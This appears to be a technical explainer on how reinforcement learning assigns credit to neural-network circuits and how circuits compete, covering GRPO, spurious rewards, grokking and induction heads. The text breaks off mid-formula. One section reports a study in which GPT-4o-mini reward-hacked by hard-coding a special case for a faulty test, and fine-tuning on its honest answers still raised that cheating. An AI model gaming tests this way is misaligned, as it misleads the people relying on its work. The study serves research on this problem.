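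Many large networks use smooth response functions that rarely output exactly zero, so their units are seldom completely silent. Silent units can also still change during training. Weight decay shrinks their weights along with all the others, and Adam, a widely used optimiser, updates weights using a running average of recent gradients, so a unit that has just fallen silent keeps changing for a while.

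### Credit for a sampled action

Since reinforcement learning provides no target, policy gradient methods sample an action $a$ in state $s$, estimate its advantage $A(s,a)$, meaning how much better it turned out than the baseline expectation, and follow

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a\mid s)\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected reward and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action. If a softmax produces the probabilities, the logit of each option $k$ changes by

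$$\Delta z_k = \eta\,A(s,a)\,\big(\mathbf 1[k=a]-p_k\big).$$

The bracket is 1 minus an action's probability if the agent took that action, and the negative of that probability otherwise. It replaces the error at the output, and backpropagation carries it to the rest of the network as before.

Suppose circuit A gives action A a logit of 2 and circuit B gives action B a logit of 1, so the agent chooses action A with probability 0.731. For simplicity, training adjusts the two logits directly. If the sampled action has an advantage of 1, the logits change as follows.

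| Sampled action | How often | Change in A's logit | Change in B's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.731 | +0.269η | −0.269η |
| B | 0.269 | −0.731η | +0.731η |

Both circuits fire every time, but when the agent samples A and does well, circuit B loses strength because it favoured an action the agent didn't take. For a single sample, the slogan is therefore true only of the circuit that favoured the chosen action, and only if that action did better than expected. If A has an advantage of −1, its logit falls by 0.269η and B's rises by the same amount.

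If both actions have the same advantage, the expected change is zero. A comes up more often, but each of its samples has a smaller effect, and $0.731 \times 0.269$ cancels $0.269 \times 0.731$ exactly. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_A] = \eta\,p_A\,p_B\,(A_A - A_B),$$

where $A_A$ and $A_B$ are the two advantages. Being chosen more often thus gives a circuit no lasting benefit. For a persistent tilt towards A, its advantage must be larger. With advantages of 1 and 0.5, A's logit rises by about 0.098η per sample on average.

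When two actions are equally good and the baseline is accurate, both advantages are zero and nothing changes. The advantages are equal but nonzero when the baseline is wrong, for instance when a developer uses the raw reward without subtracting anything.

Language models usually receive their reward only at the end of a long response. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular method for training with such rewards, Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to a question, and a program marks each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are right, each of these gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. All the tokens (words and word fragments) in a response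 get the same advantage.

A needless phrase in a correct response gets credit, like the leg twitch in Udell's lollipop example. This credit cancels out on average if the phrase is just as common in wrong responses. If the phrase is more common in correct responses, it keeps some credit even if the answers never depended on it.

### Drift towards one action

The probabilities can still drift when the expected change is zero. In the example with two equal advantages of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each sample of A widens the gap between the logits by 0.054, and each sample of B narrows it by 0.146. These changes add up to a random walk. After 100 samples, the gap has typically moved by nearly 0.9 in either direction, so a policy that initially chose A 73% of the time might now choose it 53% or 87% of the time.

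Nothing pulls the policy back to where it started. The walk also slows down as the policy nears certainty. When the probability of A is 99%, another sample of A widens the gap by only 0.002, and samples of B, which could reverse the drift, come up only once in a hundred tries. The policy therefore spends more of its time close to one extreme as training continues, although neither action is better.

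Chance largely determines which extreme it approaches. Smaller steps and larger batches slow the drift, and developers can counter it by adding a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out. If a circuit takes over in this way, its dominance is not evidence that it was more useful during training.

### Circuits that took no part

Pope and Turner hold that an outcome probably doesn't reinforce a heuristic that took no part in producing it. Turner has also argued that credit assignment can't penalise thoughts that did not occur. If someone licks a lollipop and it tastes awful, the thoughts that led to the lick become less likely, but thoughts that never came up do not.

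Both claims follow from the activity-times-error rule when a circuit is completely inactive, apart from the side effects of weight decay and the optimiser. They are also a good first approximation for an agent that learns only from its own actions. But a heuristic can be active without determining the action. Circuit B, for example, is active whenever the agent samples A, and if A then goes badly, training strengthens B.

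In the same way, when a model reasons in writing, training can penalise a thought it did not write, provided it was somewhat inclined to write it. When the token it samples gets a positive advantage, the logits of all the other tokens fall in proportion to their probabilities. With an advantage of 1, the logit of a token that had a 20% chance falls by 0.2η, even though that token was not sampled.

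In supervised learning, the data supply the right answer regardless of what the network would have done, so training can strengthen a circuit that has never determined the output. Under cross-entropy, the logit of the right answer rises by $\eta(1-p)$, where $p$ is its current probability. In the two-action example, a label of B raises B's logit by 0.731η even when the network would have chosen A. The difference from a policy gradient is larger when the right answer is improbable. If its probability is 0.001, its advantage is 1 and all other answers have an advantage of 0, a policy gradient changes nothing in 999 samples out of 1,000, and its logit rises by about 0.001η on average. A label raises it by 0.999η on the first step.

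*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) found a corresponding difference between finished models. Among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning on the model's own samples tends towards those closest to the original model, while supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far from it. Supervised fine-tuning erased more of what the models already knew, even when both methods did about equally well on the new task.

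Credit can also go to an action that never led to a reward. Leon Lang points this out in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* for actor-critic methods, in which a second network, the critic, estimates the value $V$ of each state. A simple estimate of the advantage is then

$$A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts the future. Suppose the critic wrongly values a new state at 0.7 because it resembles a good one, and the agent arrives there from a state valued at 0.2. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and no reward, the advantage is 0.43. Training then strengthens whatever led the agent there, at least until the critic corrects its estimate.

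### Credit earned in another context

Shared weights also complicate the claim about non-participating heuristics, because a circuit that receives credit in one context can become stronger in another. This is easy to study in transformers, which predict the next token at every position in a text and use the same weights at all positions.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, asked why transformers represent information that doesn't help them predict the next token. They divided the gradient into three parts by route. The direct part comes from the next-token prediction at the position where the feature occurs. The pre-cached part comes from later positions, which can use attention to retrieve what the network computed earlier. The shared part doesn't pass through the feature's representation at that position,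 but it changes the same weights because the network also uses them elsewhere.

One experiment tested these routes by training small networks on sequences with a random first half. In one task, the second half consisted of the tokens that had most often followed the token "A" in the first. Noting during the first half whether the preceding token was "A" helps to predict the second half, but not the random tokens in the first. One change to training blocked the pre-cached gradients, and another gave the two halves separate weights. The networks represented this information least reliably with both changes in place, and restoring either route improved the representation. Without pre-cached gradients, the networks couldn't learn the task.

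Rofin and colleagues then studied a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares affect which moves are legal next and others don't. They repeated the training run with the same random seed and data order, and measured how far each part of the gradient moved the representation of a square towards its final form. A positive number in the table means that part of the gradient helped build the representation. Each range is a 95% confidence interval.

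| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The direct part of the credit is indistinguishable from zero for squares that don't affect the next move. The network still learned to represent these squares, though less accurately, and most of the credit seems to have come through shared weights. The sizes are approximate because the calculation adds up first-order estimates over all of training.

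Some features depend on these indirect routes more than others. In small models trained on children's stories, blocking the pre-cached gradients raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but the models still learned simple grammatical categories about as well.

A learning rule of this kind changes weights, which contain no record of when they were useful. A heuristic that helped an agent in one setting can therefore become stronger in another where it never contributed to a reward. In the Othello network, the relevant computations were at least active and useful at some point in training, so Pope and Turner's claim holds if "took no part" covers all of training and every weight that the heuristic shares with others.

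### Training on honest answers

Credit also goes to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a post by Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, describes a test in which all the answers were good but some of the reasoning was not.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass all the tests, the model had to cheat by writing a special case for the wrong one. The researchers used a system prompt to encourage this if necessary, and the model cheated in 28% of its responses. They sampled ten responses per problem, selected honest ones with the help of another language model, and checked the results by hand, which left 146 responses. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these responses without the prompt that had encouraged cheating.

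On new problems from the same source, the fine-tuned model cheated more than the original model. A model trained on its honest responses with the prompt left in place cheated less. Removing the prompt led to almost as much cheating as ordinary training on only cheating responses. One commenter called this comparison misleading because the ordinary training kept the prompt, and a model that trains on cheating under such a prompt may learn mainly to follow the prompt.

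The likely cause is the reasoning that preceded the answers. Half of the responses mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. Some discussed a workaround before settling on an honest solution. Fine-tuning made all this text more likely in a context that did not call for it.

Azarbal and colleagues also considered subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. This works best between copies of the same model, so they used GPT-4o-mini's responses to train other models. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training. But every model cheated more than it did when trained with the prompt in place. Subliminal learning therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may add to the effect in GPT-4o-mini.

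The size of the error could plausibly explain both directions, though nobody in the discussion tested this. One commenter suggested that GPT-4o-mini already assigned a high probability to honest answers but a low one to reasoning about tests. A token with a probability of 90% gets a correction of 0.1η, while a token with a probability of 10% gets 0.9η, so training would have changed the reasoning more than the answers. In a model that usually cheated, the honest answers would have had the low probability and received the larger corrections.

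Turner, who had suggested the experiment, saw the result as support for his view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, so the reason for a choice matters as well as the choice. A commenter replied that this combines two claims: that the reasoning a model writes down affects how it generalises, and that the internal computations behind the text do too. The experiment tests only the first. The gradient favours whatever change most easily makes the text more likely, which could strengthen a different computation from the one that produced it.

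The result for GPT-4o strengthens this reply. A different model generated the training text, so the training couldn't have reinforced GPT-4o's own earlier computations, yet the text was enough to produce the result. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, which supplies a target for every token, so it bears on Turner's claim about reward only by analogy.

Another objection was that if the filter mainly discards problems that invite cheating, a model may be able to do no more than talk about cheating on the problems that remain. The researchers replied that even on problems that invited cheating, they often got an honest response by sampling ten times. They agreed that fine-tuning on the answers without the reasoning would be a valuable further test. Oliver Daniels also disputed the work's novelty, pointing out that researchers had already widely discussed before 2022 how models can receive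 high reward for the wrong reasons.

### Rewards without information

If firing were enough for a circuit to be reinforced, a model's habits should get stronger even when the reward has nothing to do with them. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps under different rewards and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

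| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The coin flip is the most informative case for the slogan. Because the advantage is unrelated to the response, the expected change under the policy gradient formula is zero. Yet the model wrote out its reasoning as program code, which it could not run, in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% after training with spurious rewards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%, so the increase in code use could account for much of the improvement.

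Activity alone did not make the habit grow. When Shao and colleagues set the chance of a reward to zero, every response received the same reward and the model did not change. Chances of 0.1%, 30% and 70% produced gains similar to those from the coin flip, though at different speeds. Sampling noise alone should weaken a habit about as often as it strengthens it, so these consistent gains suggest that the algorithm is biased.

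In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues trace the bias to clipping. GRPO often takes several steps on one batch of responses. To keep these steps from going too far, it stops pushing a token's probability once the ratio of its new value to its old one leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.85 can rise to 1 without reaching the upper limit (1.02), but clipping stops its fall at 0.68. For a token at 0.02, the limits are 0.024 and 0.016, so clipping restrains movement in both directions. Random pushes therefore tend to favour what the model was already likely to write.

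Chen and colleagues dispute that this bias provides a meaningful learning signal, based on a limit they derive on its size. In their account, clipping reduces the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads probability across possible outputs, which makes the model more confident in what it already tends to write. They also find that lower entropy alone doesn't guarantee better answers. A common first-order approximation predicts no change in entropy under random rewards, but it omits clipping and the higher-order effects of each step.

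The two groups also disagree about which models benefit. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, spurious rewards often had no effect on Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Chen and colleagues report gains in the Llama and QwQ families as well as in Qwen models, and offer a model of mismatched rewards to explain when these gains occur.

Some of the improvement on MATH-500 may come from memory. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning the model had seen test problems during its original training. Shao and colleagues' results on the 2025 AIME, a competition held after the models' training data ended, fit this explanation. On that test, rewards for right answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies particular layers through which spurious rewards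 activate memorised answers. But it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and a model might also learn to answer a question it had never seen.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples, since prompting requires no further training. If a better prompt can produce the same improvement, the training may mostly have changed which existing method the model uses.

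These disputes are about how much the accuracy gains mean. The growth of the coding habit when rewards are assigned by coin flip is still the closest thing to support for the slogan. That growth seems to depend on clipping, a detail of the algorithm, because the policy gradient without clipping does not favor common habits.

### One format displaces the others

Experiments with a real reward show how the advantage and the initial frequency of a behaviour interact. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch so that the researchers knew exactly which solution formats each model had seen. Solutions were written as simple code in the TinyGSM dataset, as code in a different style in OpenMathInstruct1, and in ordinary language in OpenMathInstruct2. The researchers then trained the models on school mathematics problems with reinforcement learning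 and counted how often each format appeared.

In a model with 150 million weights that had seen all three datasets, TinyGSM's format displaced the others within the first pass through the problems. Single-attempt accuracy also rose most during that pass. The chance that at least one of 64 attempts was right fell slightly towards the end, because the attempts had become more alike. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model preserved some solutions in ordinary language, and final accuracy was similar.

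The expected policy gradient explains why a modest difference in accuracy can have such an extreme result. If one format is more accurate by a constant amount, its logit keeps rising relative to the other's until the other format has almost disappeared. The formats' initial shares affect how fast this happens, but not which one comes to dominate. This closely matches one of Zhao and colleagues' models, which began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but ended with TinyGSM's, the more accurate format.

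In a second model, the OpenMathInstruct1 format took over even though TinyGSM's was again more accurate, and overall accuracy dropped. This model had seen twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 data but started with a similar mixture of formats. Average accuracy therefore doesn't determine which format takes over. Formats may succeed on different problems, and practice may improve one format faster than another, which changes the advantages as training goes on. The model also generates its own training data, so an early shift affects which formats it practises. The experiment doesn't show whether any of these effects, or chance, explains the result.

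In most runs, though, the format that won was the one with the highest accuracy before reinforcement learning. Model size also mattered. Models with a billion weights tended to settle on ordinary language, and one did so even though this had been its rarest format at the start. Zhao and colleagues tracked output formats rather than circuits, so we can't tell from their results whether the circuits for the displaced formats decayed or only lost influence.

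### How much of the network changes

Drori's method for finding shards relies on changes to weights. In *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, he notes that many researchers expect reinforcement learning merely to boost or suppress a few circuits that a language model already has. He cites *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, in which Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that, across seven algorithms and ten models, reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of the weights and left the rest effectively unchanged.

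The changed weights seem to be the ones that matter. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned only those weights, the model matched the test accuracy of full fine-tuning. Training runs with different random seeds, data and algorithms also changed more of the same weights than chance would predict, so which weights change depends at least partly on the original model.

The policy gradient suggests one reason why the updates are sparse. A model that learns from its own samples is corrected mostly on text it was already fairly likely to write. Mukherjee and colleagues make a similar conjecture, attributing the sparsity mainly to training on data near the model's current behaviour. Clipping the gradients and penalising departures from the original model made little difference. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) finds that changes in the outputs are sparse too, with reinforcement learning noticeably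 changing the model's predictions for only a small fraction of tokens.

But a small set of changed weights can involve many circuits. The changes occurred in nearly all of the network's weight matrices and were nearly full-rank in almost every one, so they could affect almost every direction in the information passing through each of those matrices. This pattern could result from strengthening a few circuits or from slightly adjusting a very large number of them.

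## How circuits compete for capacity

Circuits compete for capacity when they need the same limited units or attention heads, or when training penalises large weights, so that every circuit kept adds to the penalty. Gradient starvation mostly affects circuits that have not yet formed, but competition for capacity can also displace a circuit that has worked well for a long time, even after the network fits its training data perfectly.

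### The cost of a logit

With plain gradient descent, weight decay is the same as adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, called the squared weight norm. Among networks that fit the data equally well, the penalty favours those with the smallest norm.

In a toy example, the right answer needs a logit of 10, and two circuits can supply it. The efficient circuit gives 2 units of logit per unit of squared norm, and the inefficient one gives 1. These ratios are constant because each circuit runs through two layers and its logit is a product of two weights, so doubling both weights quadruples both the logit and the squared norm. In a single-layer circuit, the logit is proportional to the weight, so the squared norm grows with the square of the logit. The last column of the table assumes single-layer circuits with logits $2w_1$ and $w_2$.

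| Source of the 10 units of logit | Squared norm, two-layer circuits | Squared norm, single-layer circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient circuit alone | 5 | 25 |
| Inefficient circuit alone | 10 | 100 |
| Half from each | 7.5 | 31.25 |
| 8 from the efficient circuit, 2 from the other | 6 | 20 |

With two layers, each unit of logit moved from the inefficient circuit to the efficient one reduces the squared norm by half a unit, so the minimum-norm solution uses only the efficient circuit. With a single layer, the minimum-norm solution uses both circuits, at $w_1 = 4$ and $w_2 = 2$, because a small contribution from the inefficient circuit adds almost nothing to the squared norm, whereas the last few units of logit from the efficient circuit add a lot.

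Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, prove the general rule. Let $P_i$ be the norm that circuit $i$ needs to produce one unit of logit, and suppose that multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^\kappa$. In a simple network of rectified linear units without biases, $\kappa$ is the number of layers. Producing $w_i$ units of logit then costs

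$$\left(w_i^{1/\kappa} P_i\right)^2 = w_i^{2/\kappa} P_i^2.$$

If all the circuits give the same outputs on the training data, the solution with the lowest total loss depends on $\kappa$. When $\kappa \ge 2$, every circuit less efficient than the best one gets zero weight. When $\kappa < 2$, all of them keep some weight, in the proportions

$$w_i \propto P_i^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}.$$

For the single-layer example, $\kappa = 1$ and the norms per unit are ½ and 1, which gives the four-to-one ratio in the table.

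The theorem describes the best solution, which gradient descent may not reach. With three layers, each additional unit of logit adds less to the weight-decay penalty than the one before, which favours whichever circuit is already large. Suppose an established circuit with $P^2 = 2$ supplies all 10 units, with a penalty of about 9.3, and a new circuit with $P^2 = 1$ could supply them with a penalty of about 4.6. Shifting logit to the new circuit raises the total penalty until the new circuit supplies about 1.1 units, after which the total falls. Below that point, weight decay works against the more efficient circuit, so an inefficient circuit that formed early can stay in place.

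### How an established circuit shrinks

Two-layer circuits have no such barrier, and a toy calculation shows how one replaces another. Let both weights in a circuit equal $u$ and let its contribution be $cu^2$, with $c = 4$ for the efficient circuit and $c = 2$ for the inefficient one. These values give the same 2 and 1 units of logit per unit of squared norm as before. With half the squared error as the loss, a residual $r$ and weight decay of strength $\lambda$, each weight changes at the rate

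$$\frac{du}{dt} = (c\,r - \lambda)\,u.$$

Suppose the inefficient circuit forms first. It stops growing when $2r = \lambda$, which leaves a residual of $\lambda/2$. Without decay, the residual would have gone to zero and the efficient circuit could not have grown. But at a residual of $\lambda/2$, the efficient circuit's weights grow at the rate $4 \times \lambda/2 - \lambda = \lambda$. As this circuit grows, it reduces the residual to $\lambda/4$, at which the inefficient circuit's weights shrink at the rate $\lambda/2$.

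The network's output hardly changes while one circuit replaces the other. With a target of 10 and $\lambda = 0.01$, it rises from 9.995 to 9.9975. The replacement is also slow. If the efficient circuit's weights start at a thousandth of their final size, they take at least $\ln(1000)/\lambda$, or about 690 units of training time, to reach it. Doubling the decay halves that time but doesn't change which circuit wins.

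### Grokking as displacement

In 2021, Power and colleagues described small networks that learned their training examples perfectly, failed on new ones, and then, after much more training, abruptly began to get the new ones right. They called this grokking. In 2023, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained it as a generalising circuit slowly displacing a memorising one.

Their main task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. There are 12,769 such pairs, and the network trains on a fraction of them. Other researchers had already worked out the general method that these networks learn. The network represents each number as a set of rotations, combines the rotations for $a$ and $b$, and gives each possible answer $c$ the logit

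$$\sum_k \cos\big(\omega_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

for a few frequencies $\omega_k$. Every term equals 1 at the right answer, while at a wrong answer some of the terms are usually much smaller.

The memorising circuit and the generalising circuit both fit the training data, but only the generalising circuit works on new data. It is also more efficient, in that it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm. The network learns it more slowly, however, so the memorising circuit dominates early in training.

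Varma and colleagues first checked in a simulation that these conditions are sufficient. Two fixed lookup tables stood in for the circuits, and training adjusted only how strongly each one counted. The simulated network grokked when all three conditions held. When the generalising table was less efficient, it never grew. When both tables learned at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss, without a delay. For the simulation's values of $\kappa = 1.2$ and norms of 1 and 2, the theorem predicts a mixture of eight parts generalising to one part memorising, so grokking doesn't require the memorising circuit to disappear.

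The theory's most distinctive predictions are about the amount of training data. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so its efficiency should fall as the dataset grows. A general rule already covers the new examples, so its efficiency should stay the same. To test this, the researchers trained networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared them with networks whose logits came almost entirely from the rotation method. As predicted, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logit when they had more data, and the generalising networks did not. Efficiency also varied considerably between random seeds.

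The two circuits are therefore equally efficient at some critical dataset size. If a network that has already grokked continues training on fewer examples than this, the memorising circuit should displace the generalising one. Varma and colleagues found this reversal, which they named ungrokking. Test accuracy dropped sharply, often to nearly zero, once the dataset was small enough. It dropped at the same dataset size for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because the strength of decay doesn't change which circuit is more efficient. They replicated the reversal on nine other tasks, and in most of them the strength of decay again didn't affect the dataset size at which accuracy dropped.

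In theory, the two circuits might share the output near the critical size, but they don't have to. Of 200 training runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six settled at a middling test accuracy, an outcome called semi-grokking. Many others stayed at such a level for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully. The researchers suspect that these networks found a series of generalising circuits, each more efficient but slower to learn than the last.

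The outcome also depended on how training began. A randomly initialised network reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples. Networks that had already generalised still had that accuracy after further training on only 800 to 1,000 examples. An established generalising circuit can therefore persist on less data than a new one seems to need, and Varma and colleagues concluded that a single critical size is an oversimplification. A barrier like the one in the three-layer example could produce this dependence on history, though their experiments don't test that explanation.

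They also followed both circuits through one training run. The network fitted its training data by step 200, when its weight norm peaked. Both circuits' logits then rose until about step 1,500 while the norm fell, so the network was at first making both circuits more efficient. Test loss began to fall only around step 3,500, and by step 6,000 the network generalised well. These measurements are rough because nobody knew how the memorising circuit worked. The researchers counted everything that the rotation method didn't explain as memorisation, which tends to overstate the generalising circuit.

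### Is weight norm the cause?

The largest gap in this account is that grokking also occurs without weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023 and suggested that gradient descent itself may also favor efficient circuits, though more weakly. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that learned general solutions to modular arithmetic without weight decay while their norm kept rising. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites earlier cases on modular addition and handwritten digits, and concludes that a falling norm is neither necessary for grokking nor a reliable sign of it.

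These results rule out weight decay and a shrinking norm as necessary causes, but they don't show that the memorising circuits were more efficient, meaning that they produced larger logits per unit of norm. Without decay, cross-entropy training keeps enlarging the logits of a network that already answers correctly, so the total norm can rise whichever circuit is growing.

With weight decay, the norm follows a regular pattern. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of equal width, with different architectures and activation functions, grokked at similar norms. Weight decay and the activation function affected how quickly they reached those norms. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation in all 14 runs that had a real delay. The speed at which the norm fell predicted the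 length of the delay, but the norm at memorisation did not. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Musat that fits this pattern and describes grokking as a search for smaller weights among solutions that already have zero training loss.

This kind of correlation doesn't show whether the falling norm causes the change, so Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) controlled the norm directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They first trained small networks on modular addition in the usual way and recorded the norm at which each one grokked. For one version of the task, this norm stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of pairs used for training rose from 30% to 65%. They then repeated the training, rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm at a fixed multiple $\rho$ of the recorded value.

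The networks grokked at every multiple between 0.85 and 1.15, so there was no single norm they had to reach. The time they took followed

$$T \propto e^{7.5\rho},$$

which means that a norm held 10% higher roughly doubled the delay. Rescaling the weights only once changed the time by no more than about 15%, because the norm soon drifted back to its usual course.

This supports a modest role for the norm, which affected how fast the change happened in these networks but not whether it happened. The result is also consistent with competition within a fixed budget, since the generalising solution took over even though the total norm couldn't fall. However, Truong and colleagues did not manipulate the circuits themselves, and their evidence comes from small artificial tasks. On another task, the delay at high norms only partly appeared. Layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal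 activity and is standard in language models, also altered the effect, because the total size of the weights then no longer sets the size of the outputs.

Limits other than the norm may also matter. Truong and colleagues review work in which researchers induced grokking by pushing networks towards sparse or low-rank weights. They also review work in which a sparse subnetwork generalised faster than a dense network of equal norm. Varma and colleagues had listed narrow layers and interference between circuits among the constraints their theory leaves out.

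### Features that share units

A layer with $n$ units can represent more than $n$ separate features through superposition, in which features are represented as directions that overlap slightly. They have to overlap because the layer has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions.

Suppose a layer with two units represents three features as arrows 120° apart, and the next layer reads each feature by measuring the activity along its arrow. If only one feature is active, at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −0.5. A rectified linear unit removes the negative readings, leaving only the active feature's. If two features are active at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, and if all three are, they cancel out and every reading is 0.

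Whether it is worthwhile for features to share units depends on how often they occur together. If three features are each active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, an active feature coincides with at least one other about 2% of the time. If each is active on half of the inputs, this happens 75% of the time. Superposition reduces competition for units when features are rare and seldom coincide, provided that later layers can discard the small errors it causes.

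It helps less when two circuits need the same attention head on the same input. The head's attention weights must sum to one, so more attention to one position means less for the others. Much of the competition in the next experiments is over what an attention layer attends to.

### Memorising Markov chains

The kinetic competition described earlier, in which a small early lead decides which of two subcircuits develops, comes from a study of in-context learning. In-context learning is a network's ability to work out a rule from the text it is given without any change to its weights. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. The number of different chains in the training data, $K$, measures how varied the data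 are.

A network can predict such sequences in two ways. It can count which symbols have followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain and requires an induction head. Or it can identify which of the $K$ training chains generated the sequence and use that chain's probabilities, which are stored in its weights. The second method works only for the training chains, but it needs less of the sequence to predict well.

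All the networks began by predicting from the overall frequency of each symbol. They then memorised if there were few chains, but abruptly formed an induction head if there were more than about 94. The induction head took about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, $K$, while memorising took longer as $K$ increased. The two were equally fast at about 94 chains.

The researchers explain the sharpness of this boundary by the self-reinforcing gate $\vartheta$ described earlier. If $\hat\pi_a$ and $\hat\pi_b$ are the probabilities that the subcircuits give to the symbol that actually came next, and $\hat\pi$ is the mixture, then training pushes the gate by

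$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial \vartheta} = \frac{\hat\pi_a-\hat\pi_b}{\hat\pi}.$$

With an even gate and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the push is 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 in favour of subcircuit $a$.

Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed. The researchers trained 64 networks at $K = 94$ on chains from the same source, changing only the seed. Some networks formed the induction head early, and the others still lacked it after 50,000 steps. The position of the boundary also varied from seed to seed, so 94 is an estimate for this set-up. Slowing the learning of the induction head roughly doubled the value of $K$ at the boundary, and giving the memorising circuit the identity of the chain raised it about tenfold.

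The boundary at $K = 94$ therefore reflects how quickly each circuit forms, not how much the network can memorise. For $K$ between about 94 and 7,000, the induction head formed first, but with enough further training the network switched to memorising the chains, which gives a lower training loss. The two circuits need conflicting attention patterns in the second attention layer. The induction head concentrates on earlier occurrences of the current symbol, whereas the memorising circuit averages over the whole sequence.

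The upper limit of about 7,000 does seem to reflect capacity. The researchers estimated it by extrapolating how the time to switch grew with $K$, and a second method gave about 5,000. They also built a reduced model of the memorising circuit. The number of chains at which the circuit lost its advantage grew roughly exponentially with the dimension of the vector that identifies the chain, up to a point. Removing one layer from the part that turns this vector into predictions reduced that number tenfold. The exponential growth may be related to superposition, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space can also grow exponentially with its dimension.

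### Three places for an induction head

Circuits can also compete when they carry out the same method in different places. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* describes three possible induction heads in a network with one head per layer, which use layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. The earlier layer records which symbol came before each position, and the later layer uses this record to find the right position and copy from it.

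The researchers varied the starting strength of two connections. The first, $\beta$, lets layer 2 use information from layer 1, so it belongs to the 1–2 circuit. The second, $\beta''$, lets layer 3 use information from layer 2, so it belongs to the 2–3 circuit. The simplest prediction is that a circuit wins when its connections start strong.

| Winning circuit | Starting strengths that favoured it | Does the simple prediction hold? |
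|---|---|---|
| Layers 2 and 3 | Large $\beta''$ | Yes |
| Layers 1 and 3 | Large $\beta$, which it doesn't use | No |
| Layers 1 and 2 | Large $\beta$ and large $\beta''$, though it uses only $\beta$ | Only in part |

The starting weights determine the winner in this simplified setting, but the proposed explanation involves all three circuits. The 1–2 and 1–3 circuits both need layer 1 to record the preceding symbol, so strengthening this shared part helps both. The 2–3 circuit uses the same layers differently and competes with both. A large $\beta''$ strengthens the 2–3 circuit, which holds back the 1–3 circuit and may allow the 1–2 circuit to grow. Plots of the training dynamics for 12 random seeds appear to support this explanation.

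Circuits that share a part don't always cooperate, however. According to the paper's formulas, the 1–3 and 2–3 circuits share the final step that reads out what layer 3 has copied, yet the network switched abruptly between them as the starting weights varied. Cooperation seems to depend on whether the circuits need the rest of the shared layers to behave in compatible ways.

The same paper also contains a contest that doesn't involve attention heads. A two-layer network could either use an induction head or memorise fixed pairs of symbols in its output layer. The memorised pairs needed no head, so they took none away from the induction circuit. But they formed first and reduced its gradient, leaving a fraction

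$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v,$$

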